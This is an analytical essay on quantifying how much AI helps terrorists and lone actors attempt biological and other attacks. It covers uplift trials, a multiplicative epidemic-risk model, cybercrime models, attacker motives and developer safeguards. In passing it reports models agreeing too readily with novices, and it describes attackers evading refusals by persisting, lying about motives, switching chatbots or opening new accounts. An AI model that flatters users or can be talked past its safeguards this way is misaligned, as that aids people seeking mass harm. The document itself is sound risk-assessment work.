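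Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using the right technical terms. Novices in a laboratory have to work out what to ask, and a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the control group but chose the right materials about as often.

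Transformer reports that Google and Anthropic challenged people to use models to plan biological attacks, and that the models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily. Assessors should therefore not apply results from novices to an insider with scientific training. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than novices.

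Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers turned off, so safeguards don't explain the modest laboratory result. In the written trial, nearly 90% of the AI group showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

Participants in both trials mostly used models from mid-2025, and later models are much more capable. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. By December 2025, OpenAI was describing its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. The trials are now more useful as guides to measuring uplift than as estimates of how much uplift current models provide.

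### How motive could change the results

The volunteers' working conditions build assumptions about the attacker into these trials. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. In the other trial, most people who did the written tasks were also paid by the hour but got no reward for good results, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to struggle with a hard problem. Nobody in either trial risked arrest, and the laboratory volunteers could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked.

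A committed attacker could get more or less uplift from AI than these volunteers did, because someone who tries harder with AI would also try harder without it.

#### Persistence

Suppose a persistent attacker has a 5% chance of solving a problem in any given month, and that AI raises this to 10%.

| Time spent | Solved without AI | Solved with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10% | 19% | 1.9 | 9 points |
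| 1 year | 46% | 72% | 1.6 | 26 points |
| 2 years | 71% | 92% | 1.3 | 21 points |

A two-month trial would overstate the ratio of success rates with and without AI for attackers who persist for a year, but understate how many more of them would succeed with AI. If novices can never solve the problem without AI, however, the gap keeps widening as they persist. Researchers can't use a short trial to distinguish these cases.

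Hong and colleagues' data contain a little evidence on this point. People who attended at least 35 sessions grew cells successfully more often than the rest, but AI raised their success rate by about the same factor as everyone's (1.28 compared with 1.25). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. That could be decisive for someone in a hurry, but would have mattered little to a slow planner like Breivik.

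AI may help half-hearted attackers get started more than it helps committed ones. People in the AI group were more likely to start the laboratory tasks. A committed attacker would probably have started without AI, while a curious sympathiser might have given up on encountering an unfamiliar term. Since sympathisers are so numerous, this could matter even if most of them never finish.

#### Fear and haste

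Some attackers will do worse than volunteers because fear or a personal crisis may lead them to skip steps, misread an answer or abandon the plan. Neither trial can show whether AI is more useful or less useful to such people than to volunteers. It might help them by reducing a confusing task to a short list of steps, or hinder them by supplying more text than they can take in. In the written trial, responses from the AI group were longer and slightly less clear, and showed more signs of frustration, even though no one was under threat.

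Attackers may also risk exposure each time they order something or ask a stranger for advice. If each contact had a 2% chance of exposing the plot, thirty contacts would expose it 45% of the time. If an AI model replaced half of those contacts, the chance would fall to 26%. A trial in which participants cannot get caught will not measure this reduction in risk.

#### Crude results

Scientists set high standards for success, but an attacker may accept less. Hong and colleagues included an easier milestone for each task, and the AI group reached it more often in every task except producing the virus, where it did so slightly less often. AI could therefore help people get a rough result even if it rarely helps them get a good one.

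Whether a rough result is dangerous depends on the weapon. A test that counts only expert-quality work is sensible for much of biology, because a half-finished virus may do nothing. The same test would underestimate the danger of a conventional attack, where a crude version of the plan may still kill people, as most successful lone actors have shown.

#### Bad advice

Volunteers in the written trial were often wrong when they felt certain. Of the answers they gave with 100% confidence, about 45% were right in the AI group and 35% in the control group. AI made people's confidence somewhat more accurate, but it also made them more confident in general.

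An attacker who acts on that confidence may fail, but confidence also affects how many people attempt an attack. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people with AI decide they are ready and attempt an attack, and 18 succeed, while 20 out of 100 people without AI do so and 10 succeed. AI has raised successes by 80% but tripled attempts, and some of the 42 failed attacks with AI might still hurt somebody.

Commitment could make this worse, since people who badly want a plan to work may not look for faults in it, but they may also check more carefully because they have only one chance. In the written trial, 83% of the AI group tried to verify what the models told them, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. A trusting attacker may therefore do better than a suspicious one when the model is right, and much worse when it is wrong.

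### Designing trials around the attacker

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, but they can vary how much volunteers want to succeed by randomly assigning both AI access and a large bonus for success, which would create four groups. If AI raised success from 10% to 15% without the bonus and from 20% to 40% with it, the model would be helping the more motivated volunteers more. But detecting a difference between the two effects that is as large as the average effect of AI takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, so a trial designed for 150 people would need about 600.

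A bonus is also an imperfect substitute for ideological motivation because it rewards success, while a would-be martyr may value the attempt itself. Hobbyists who care about a harmless task for its own sake might be a better comparison if researchers randomly assign them to the two groups.

Some other changes would be cheaper:

- **Run some trials for longer and allow homework.** Hong and colleagues barred participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions, which few determined attackers would accept.
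- **Report results by time spent.** A curve showing how many people had succeeded after 10, 50 and 150 hours would let an assessor pick the point that fits the attacker. Researchers should keep the people who leave in the analysis, because AI may affect who stays. In the laboratory trial this was a minor problem, since 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the control group left early or missed too many sessions.
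- **Set several levels of success in advance.** These should include a crude result that would satisfy the attacker in the threat model.
- **Let participants decide when they are ready.** Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts. A single final attempt, at a time of the participant's choosing, would be closer to the position of someone who can attack only once, and would show how often AI makes people overconfident.
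- **Add a risk of detection.** Some requests for materials or advice could carry a small chance of ending the exercise.

Trials also need to cover conventional attacks. Both trials dealt only with biology, while the evidence on bombings, shootings and attacks on infrastructure comes from tests of models' answers, so the evidence is weaker for the kinds of attack that ideological actors choose most often. Researchers could safely fill part of this gap with harmless tasks that require similar abilities, such as planning a complicated lawful event on a small budget or assembling an unfamiliar but safe device. Investigators who have worked on real plots could help choose the tasks, because they know where past attackers went wrong.

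## Turning measured help into a risk estimate

To turn an uplift trial's result into a risk estimate, an assessor also needs to know how many people could use the help, how many of them would try, and how much harm would follow. Righetti built one of the few public models that does this for a biological attack. It covers lone actors, defined broadly as one to five people acting without direction from a state or organisation, who make a known virus and release it. The model counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

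Righetti asks how much more likely an epidemic would become given a hypothetical trial result. In this trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make such a virus by ten percentage points and helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found nothing close to a ten-point rise, but newer models could have a larger effect.

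### Six numbers multiplied together

The model extends the usual product of attempt rate, success rate and severity:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti calculates the first four terms separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. All three groups include only people who could afford the equipment.

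American universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates (with a discount for smaller classes and outdated skills), by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000 people, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. The same method gives about 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

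Laboratory success is the share of people who could make the virus under good conditions, without having to evade the police. Righetti sets it at 20% for PhDs, 1% for science graduates and 0.1% for everyone else. Experts disagree strongly about this. Some interviewees thought that even a PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses.

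Operational success covers everything else, from setting up a laboratory to avoiding arrest. Possible comparisons point in very different directions. In a database of CBRN plots, 26% of the individuals who sought a weapon obtained one. Only 2 of 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War injured the target, but 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. Righetti also adjusts the rate upwards, because someone who can do the laboratory work is probably competent at other things. The summary table gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups. (It labels this row as the share "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

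The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is 20% for all groups. This figure is the rounded product of three judgements: a 40% chance that known viruses could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The average death toll, 2.5 million, comes from records of natural epidemics.

### How long attackers persist

Persistence affects laboratory success, though it isn't one of the six terms. Righetti uses Rose Hadshar's estimates of how long attackers spent on 13 CBRN plots and 14 other lone-actor plots, most of which involved explosives. Righetti compared these estimates with a forecasting survey and, as a rough check, with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

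The conclusion is that half of the remaining attackers give up each time the length of the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. These percentages could be too low, because many of the plots ended in arrest and those attackers might otherwise have continued for longer, or too high, because databases probably miss people who lost interest after a few weeks.

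Combining these shares with the survey's median success rates for science graduates gives almost exactly the 1% in the model.

| Effort before stopping | Share of attackers | Laboratory success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | Close to 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| Over 12 months | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| All | 100% | | 0.97% |

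More than half of the successes come from the 8% who last over a year. If every attacker in this group were that persistent, their laboratory success rate would be 7% without AI, and the annual risk of an epidemic from all three groups would rise from about 0.17% to 0.41%. Righetti assumes the same persistence for all three groups and doesn't separate motives, so an assessor modelling a committed ideologue should change the persistence assumption first.

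Persistence also affects how much a faster method would help. In Righetti's example, eight of ten attackers will work for one month and two will work for three. Each attacker has a 10% chance of success after one month and a 50% chance after three, so the expected number of successes is 1.8. An AI model that lets people do three months' work in one raises the expected number to 5. If all ten had been willing to work for three months anyway, the expected number would already have been 5, and saving time would not have increased it.

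### How many people would try

In this model, an attempt means at least a month of serious effort in a given year to make a virus for use as a weapon. Nobody has a direct count of the people who make such attempts, so Righetti compares several indirect estimates.

One estimate starts from past cases. A database lists 13 individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. If about half were science graduates, the rate among 20 million graduates is about 0.01 per million a year. A second estimate uses other rare violence, such as assassination plots, mass shootings and pilots deliberately crashing airliners. A third starts from the perhaps 0.2% of American adults who hold views that could justify an epidemic, such as a wish to see humanity disappear. Righetti multiplies their number by the rate at which people in other extremist movements turn to violence. The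 fourth estimate comes from a survey of 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

The final rates are 0.3 per million a year for PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. PhDs get the highest rate because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Righetti treats the survey as an upper bound. It suggested much higher rates, with a central answer of about 10 per million for PhDs. Putting that figure and the survey's figure for non-experts into the model gives an epidemic about every 25 years without any help from AI, which supports discounting the survey.

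The main text's comparison with assassinations also contains an error. It gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million people a year. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, based on the same 32 plots among all American adults since the Second World War. With about 175 million adults over some 75 years, the appendix figure is correct. The appendix's final rate is one in a billion, which is thirty times lower than the model's rate of 0.03 per million for science graduates.

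The rates can also be checked by working out how many attempts they imply. If they apply to everyone in each group, not only to those able to succeed, there should be two to three attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 over thirty years. The database contains only 13 individuals, but many attempts may never become public. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten Americans a year intend to use ricin, a toxin, while the public record shows about one every three years.

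### The published result and its reviewers

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing its parameters at random from their ranges. Without AI, the chance of an epidemic from a lone-actor attack is 0.15% a year (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%). If AI reached both capability thresholds and developers added no safeguards, the chance would be about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helped to identify more dangerous viruses, the chance would be 1.3% and expected deaths would be about 52,000.

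Six experts and five superforecasters then made their own estimates. Their overall median was 0.1% a year without AI (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%), or 2,000 and 8,000 deaths. They expected AI to multiply the risk by about six, while Righetti expected about seven. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would be. They also disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

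The experts expected AI to make fewer additional people capable than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI, while the published simulation's rose from 89,000 to 981,000. One reviewer could not see AI solving a lone attacker's technical problems at all, and another expected a stronger effect than most people do.

Forecasters will not be able to settle these disagreements soon by observing whether such an epidemic occurs. At a risk of 0.15% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%, and at 1% a year it is still 90%. Forecasters can improve their estimates of laboratory success by watching trials, but they would learn very little about the overall annual risk from ten years without an epidemic.

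### Recomputing it by hand

The table below multiplies the central values in Righetti's summary table. Where AI changes a value, the arrow shows the change.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% | |
| People able to do it | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 | 152,100 → 1,426,200 |
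| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
| Releases a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 | 0.0087 → 0.0688 |

Multiplying the total number of releases by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it.

Before AI, PhDs account for about 70% of the risk but are only 13% of the people able to carry out an attack. With AI, science graduates account for 63% of the risk. The number of capable people rises more than ninefold, but the risk rises only about eightfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with lower attempt rates.

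These products are somewhat higher than the published figures of 0.15% and about 1.0%. Part of the difference comes from the inputs. Righetti's detailed tables give an operational success rate of 26% for the two groups without PhDs, not the 33% in the summary. With 26%, the products are 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the published results. (A passage in the text gives 50%, which would make them 0.20% and 2.0%.)

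The rest of the difference comes from the simulation. The parameters have skewed distributions, with a long tail of high values, and the published central figures appear to be medians. Multiplying central values doesn't generally give the median of the simulated results, especially when some of those values are means. The clearest example is deaths, where multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 a year, but the published figure is 2,000. The 2.5 million is the mean of a skewed distribution running from 0.1 million to 10 million, and the median is nearer 1 million.

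Expected harm is an average, so it depends on the mean attempt rate rather than the median. If an attempt rate is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10, the median is 1 but the mean is 3.7. In Righetti's estimate from beliefs, the median number of attempts by American adults is 0.1 a year and the mean is 0.46. The published medians therefore probably understate the long-run average, and an assessor who compares them with a limit on expected deaths should ask for the means as well.

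### How much rests on intent

In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the attempt rates for everyone without a PhD, reasoning that more people may try once they know that AI improves their odds. No trial measured this effect. The next table changes only the attempt rates. In every row except the second, the rates for people without PhDs still double in the AI scenario.

| Attempt rates | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
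|---|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 0.17% | 1.4% | 1.2 points |
| No increase when AI arrives | 0.17% | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| PhDs no more willing than science graduates | 0.06% | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| People without PhDs thirty times less willing, as in the appendix | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.16 points |
| Everyone ten times more willing | 1.7% | 14% | 12 points |

Nearly half of the added risk in the first row depends on the doubling. Three reviewers considered a similar increase in intent too speculative, though others thought attempts would rise in every case.

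The third row reflects a disagreement about who becomes a terrorist. Several reviewers thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, partly because they are better off, while others argued the opposite. If people with PhDs are no more willing to attack than science graduates, AI multiplies the risk by about 18, compared with 8 in the first row, because more of the people who already want to attack couldn't have done so without AI.

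In the fourth row, most of the added risk comes from PhDs, whose laboratory success Righetti assumes will double. A trial with novices wouldn't test that assumption.

The attempt rates can also account for most of the published uncertainty. The stated ranges for PhDs and science graduates run from a tenth of the central value to ten times it. Scaling all the rates together by those factors gives an estimate of 0.14% to 14% with AI, nearly the same as the published interval of 0.15% to 13%. This comparison is rough because the simulation varies the other terms too. Still, better laboratory trials alone would probably not narrow the interval much.

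The break-even rule suggests that a uniform doubling is unlikely to be right for any particular motive. Under Righetti's figures, AI raises a science graduate's chance of releasing a virus from about 0.3% to 3.6%, and of causing an epidemic from 0.07% to 0.7%. If two attackers had the same skills and the same AI model, and each needed a 3% chance of success, the one who counted a release as success would start trying, but the one who counted only an epidemic would not.

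Skill and intent can have a very large combined effect. In Righetti's simulations, raising laboratory success among science graduates to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

### Cybercrime, where money sets limits

Assessors have much better records of cybercrime than of bioterrorism. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the cybercrime records in nine risk models, each of which combines estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Six of the models cover attacks such as phishing, data theft and ransomware on financially attractive targets. Two cover sabotage of infrastructure, and one covers espionage by a leading state.

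The paper grades attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from hobbyists to the most capable states. It doesn't treat intent as a separate dimension, on the grounds that the type of attacker and the method determine it. This works well for ransomware, where the attacker usually wants a ransom, but less well for an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic, which a criminal might use for extortion and a hacktivist to silence an opponent.

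A profit motive limits both attempts and damage, since unprofitable attacks aren't worth making and a ruined victim cannot pay. The cybersecurity models largely start from records of past crime, which already reflect these limits, so modellers don't have to calculate them separately. But an assessor who reuses the same numbers for an ideological attacker will assume the same limits. Suppose criminals shut down a company for a week, causing $1 million in losses, and restore its systems once it pays. If a saboteur with the same skills keeps the company shut for a month, and the losses continue at the same rate, the damage is about $4 million.

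The choice of scenarios also favours familiar attackers. The researchers preferred attacks that were common in the past and dropped any they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That is sensible for estimating this year's losses, but less suitable for modelling an attacker who has wanted to damage a power station for years and lacks only the skill. Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lets attackers move to larger, better-defended targets, but the type of attacker stays the same.

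All nine models measure harm in dollars for consistency, although the researchers acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure could kill people. This choice suits theft better than terrorism, because a terrorist may consider an attack a success only if it kills people. Two attacks that each cost $10 million count as equal in the models, even if one kills twenty people and the other kills nobody.

The estimation method is weakest for the factors that motive affects most. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and the researchers used a language model to imitate experts for the other scenarios. When tested on the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the human ones,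 by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about these quantities. An assessor can therefore trust the method's success rates more than its estimates of how many people will attack or how often.

### Which terms AI changes for terrorism

Kempkey and colleagues consider three ways wars could make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves. They judge the direction of each change but not its size.

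| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People bring skills home from a war zone | Rise unlikely | Rise likely soon, highly likely as AI advances | Rise a realistic possibility |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Rise likely with capable AI agents | Rise likely with capable AI agents | Rise a realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Rise a realistic possibility | Rise a realistic possibility | Rise a realistic possibility |

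These phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and a "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. Kempkey and colleagues are moderately confident about the first two pathways. They are least confident about coordination, because they know of no case in which AI brought together groups that could not otherwise have worked together. In all their judgements, they assume that capable AI reaches terrorists, and they don't forecast when that will happen.

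The middle row is consistent with Righetti's decision to raise the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. It can't show whether doubling attempts is right, because a likely rise could be very small. If there is a 65% chance that attempts rise by 2%, a rise is "likely", but the expected increase is only 1.3%.

Kempkey and colleagues expect severity to change least when AI helps with planning, because physical obstacles remain. Righetti similarly keeps the death toll fixed unless AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who always wanted to cause an epidemic, but would be less reasonable for one who chooses a more ambitious attack because AI makes it seem possible.

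### An enemy who adapts

All these models multiply probabilities, a method that engineers developed for systems such as nuclear power stations. An attacker, unlike a faulty valve, may look for the weakest part of the system.

In a 2008 review, the US National Research Council objected to how the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment treated terrorists' choices. The department had assigned probabilities to choices such as which biological agent to use, much as an engineer would to the failure of a part. The council argued that terrorists choose in response to what defenders do and what the terrorists expect to achieve, so analysts should model how they make those decisions.

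In an invented example, 80% of past attackers used method A, which works half the time, and 20% used method B, which works 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 48%. An AI model then raises the success rate of B to 60%. An analyst who assumes attackers will choose methods in the same proportions predicts an overall rate of 52%, but if every attacker switches to B, the rate will be 60%. The rise is then 12 percentage points, three times the 4 points predicted, even though the analyst's estimate for each method was correct.

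Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox also argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011) that attackers can investigate their options before choosing one, so they may act on information the defender lacks. Even an unbiased, well-calibrated expert can then predict the wrong behaviour.

Suppose an AI model's plan for a new attack has a 30% chance of working, and the attacker also has a familiar method that works half the time. The attacker can test the new plan first, use it if it works, and otherwise fall back on the familiar method. The overall chance of success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. An expert who correctly estimates the new plan's chance at 30%, but concludes that the attacker will ignore it, would predict only 50%.

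#### Replies to the objection

One reply is to calculate the attacker's choice within the model. In a game-theoretic model, the analyst specifies what each side wants, knows and can do, then works out the attacker's best response to each defence. This models the switch from A to B directly. It would also replace Righetti's doubling of attempts with a calculated change. Righetti suggests that later work could formally link success and attempts.

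The analyst now has to estimate what the attacker values, which may be harder than estimating the attempt rate. Attackers may also fail to find their best option, or prefer a weapon they know. The results for fixed shares and for a perfectly adaptable attacker can serve as the two ends of a range, here 52% and 60%. An assessor can then judge where a group falls in that range from how readily it has changed its methods before.

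A second reply is to use scenarios, in which the analyst assumes that somebody wants to carry out a particular attack and asks how far they would get with AI's help. Experts playing the attacker can notice a change of plan that a fixed formula would leave out. Scenarios are useful for finding dangerous combinations of abilities, but they don't estimate how often anyone will try, so they can't by themselves give an expected harm. A vivid scenario may also seem more likely than it is.

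The third reply is to report ranges and look for decisions that make sense across them. Brown and Cox recommend a version of this, robust decision analysis, for cases where attackers may know more than defenders. After reviewing the debate over quantifying terrorism, Righetti advises keeping models simple, explaining the reasoning and including a range of expert opinion. These practices make the assumptions easier to challenge, but a wide interval doesn't by itself account for attackers adapting. If the simulation draws the number of attempts and the chance of success independently, it will give too little weight to futures in which better odds attract more attackers.

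The objection is strongest against a model that ranks different attacks, since an attacker can switch between them. Righetti considers a single kind of attack, so switching is less of a problem within the model, but some new attempts might come from people who would otherwise have used bombs. The added deaths should then exclude those the bombs would have caused. This correction is tiny for an epidemic that kills millions, but it could remove most of the increase for a small attack.

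### Reporting results by motive

An assessor can keep the multiplication and still show how much the risk estimate depends on the attacker's motive. The following procedure separates test results from the assessor's assumptions.

1. Give each motive its own row and say what would count as success for it. Someone who wants an epidemic and someone who wants a frightening news story need different success rates.
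2. Set a range for the attempt rate in each row and name the record behind it. If there is no suitable record, say so, and don't borrow a rate from another motive without explaining why.
3. Decide how long this attacker would persist, then take the success rates with and without AI for that amount of effort.
4. Calculate the expected harm without AI, then again with AI while holding attempts fixed. The difference shows what the measured uplift adds if nobody changes their mind about attacking.
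5. Calculate it a third time with the expected change in attempts, including any switch from other methods. Label this change as a judgement and give the reason for its size.
6. Report the mean, the median and a range, and keep deaths separate from financial losses.
7. Work out how many attempts the baseline implies over the last thirty years, and compare that with the historical record.

The invented example below applies this to an attack that would kill 1,000 people. AI raises every attacker's success rate from 1% to 5%.

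| Motive | Attempts a year | Expected deaths without AI | With AI, same attempts | With AI, changed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants mass death | 0.2, rising to 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Wants political concessions | 0.05, no change | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wants a fee from a sponsor | 0, rising to 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 12.5 | 23.5 |

The measured uplift adds ten deaths a year to the estimate, and the assumed change in attempts adds another eleven. Ten of those eleven come from the first row, so the assessor should spend most of the remaining effort on that row's motive. If its attempt rate could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate for that row alone ranges from 2 to 200 deaths a year with AI.

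The table also shows when the disagreement about new attackers matters. On the central estimates, a developer that will accept no more than 10 expected deaths a year can decide from the fourth column alone, whatever happens to the attempt rate. A developer with a limit of 15 also needs to judge whether AI would double the number of people who try to cause mass death.

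## Choosing safeguards when the attacker is hard to deter

Developers can't do much about how many people want to cause mass death, but they can choose their safeguards, and different safeguards stop different people. In the break-even formula, punishment raises what an attacker loses by failing (*L*), while higher prices and delays increase the money or time an attempt takes (*c*). Refusals, guards and arrests before an attack lower the chance of success (*p*). A quick recovery reduces what the attacker gains (*G*), and a lack of publicity can also reduce the value of the attempt itself (*A*).

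The three invented attackers from the break-even example would all attempt an attack with a 45% chance of success. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held fixed, to deter each attacker.

| Term | Profit-seeker | Results-minded ideologue | Would-be martyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from failure (*L*) | 50 to 64 | 5 to 64 | 5 to 85 |
| Cost of trying (*c*) | 10 to 18 | 10 to 42 | 10 to 54 |
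| Chance of success (*p*) | 45% to 40% | 45% to 14% | 45% to 3% |
| Gain from success (*G*) | 100 to 83 | 100 to 28 | 100 to 2 |

A small change in any row stops the profit-seeker. Punishment alone would stop the results-minded ideologue only if prison mattered about thirteen times as much to that person as it does now, and courts can't make someone mind prison more by lengthening the sentence. Removing the would-be martyr's reward for the attempt itself wouldn't be enough either, because with *A* at zero the martyr becomes the results-minded ideologue, who also attacks.

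Lowering *p*, the attacker's chance of success, helps even when it deters nobody. If a safeguard cuts *p* from 45% to 20%, the profit-seeker stops. Both ideologues carry on but succeed less than half as often. Raising the cost of an attack can also stop someone who isn't deterred, if they can't afford it.

Arrest affects a different term in the model depending on when it happens. An arrest during the preparations makes the plan fail, so it works against all attackers, including those who don't fear punishment. After an attack, arrest is a punishment, and a would-be martyr doesn't expect to live to face it.

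### Evidence on punishment and denial

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with a loss, from deterrence by denial, which persuades the attacker that the attack won't work. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined examples of both, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger defences at American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials outside them increased. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986 as punishment, attacks on American and British targets rose temporarily.

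Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?*, searched more than 20,000 publications and found only seven evaluations that met a moderate standard of rigour. These suggested that airport screening reduced hijackings, though there was some sign that other attacks increased. Dugan and colleagues, however, found that screening had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. It is therefore fairly clear that screening reduced hijackings, but less clear that it deterred ideologically motivated attackers.

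Punishment has a worse record. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) studied six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland and found that only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a lower risk of new attacks. The measures generally provoked a backlash. In the formula, a crackdown that angers a community may raise *A* by more than it raises *L*.

The threat of punishment may still deter the people an attacker relies on. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, point out that terrorist networks include financiers and other supporters, who may have more to lose than the person who carries out the attack. In AI misuse, these people could include an employee who is asked to share restricted access, or a supplier who is asked not to check an order.

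None of these studies involved AI, but they give a developer some reason to prefer safeguards that make attacks fail over safeguards that rely on scaring attackers, at least against ideological actors.

### When a blocked attacker switches

Enders and Sandler's results raise the problem of substitution, where an attacker who can't use one method or target chooses another. Profit-seekers can substitute too, but many can earn money legally instead, whereas an ideologue who gives up one method still wants to advance the cause. An assessor should therefore expect a larger share of ideologues than of profit-seekers to switch.

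Suppose the blocked method has success rate *p*₁ and severity *s*₁, the replacement has *p*₂ and *s*₂, and a share *d* of the blocked attackers switch. Blocking the first method reduces expected harm if

*d* × *p*₂ × *s*₂ < *p*₁ × *s*₁

If the first method has a 20% chance of killing 30 people, its expected toll is six deaths. If the replacement has a 50% chance of killing five, its expected toll is 2.5. Blocking the first method therefore cuts expected deaths by more than half, even if every attacker switches to the replacement.

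Blocking one kind of attack can also increase deaths if attackers switch to a deadlier one. Suppose a hostage-taking has a 50% chance of killing two people, and the alternative is a bomb with a 50% chance of killing five. Blocking hostage-takings then increases expected deaths if more than 40% of the attackers switch to bombs.

The attacker's aim helps predict which of these will happen. Someone who wants as many deaths as possible has presumably picked the method they expect to kill the most people, so their second choice should kill fewer. Someone who wants attention or concessions may have picked a method that kills few people, and their second choice could be deadlier.

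There is a strong case for blocking AI help with biological weapons, even if the attacker then switches to a conventional weapon. Righetti's central figures imply about 18,000 expected deaths (0.7% of 2.5 million) from an attempt by a science graduate with AI help, compared with a little over one from a typical lone-actor plot in Europe. Even if Righetti's estimate were a thousand times too high, the switch would still reduce expected deaths.

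Switching to another chatbot is different, because the attacker keeps the same plan. A refusal by one developer only reduces *p* to what it would be with the next best tool. When estimating a safeguard's value, an assessor should therefore assume that a refused attacker will use that tool rather than no AI.

### Safeguards around the model

Refusals lower *p* for everyone and don't require the developer to know who is asking. They work less well against attackers who persist or lie about why they are asking. OpenAI's latest changes address such lies for one subject, past mass attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will stop reconstructing these attacks or comparing in detail how much harm they did, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". This may also lower *A*, since an attacker who hopes for notoriety gets less material to admire. ChatGPT will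 also be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

Identity checks add a little to *c* for each account, and they raise *L* by making arrest more likely. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, Anthropic's policy from July 2026 provides for biometric identity verification on consumer accounts. Suppose getting a false identity past such a check costs $20. A fraud gang that needs 10,000 accounts would spend $200,000, while someone planning a single attack would spend $20, or nothing if they don't mind the police learning their name afterwards. Identity checks therefore guard mostly against profit-seekers, unless the developer uses them to decide who gets access to what.

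Under tiered access, the developer offers the riskiest capabilities only to people with a good reason to have them. This lowers *p* for nearly all outsiders, whatever their motive. It does little against an insider such as Zhang's radicalised microbiologist, who would qualify for access.

Account bans hurt a criminal business that depends on its accounts, but they only delay an ideologue who can open another one. A ban can even make things worse, because it warns the user and the developer can no longer see what that person is doing.

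### Materials, targets and recovery

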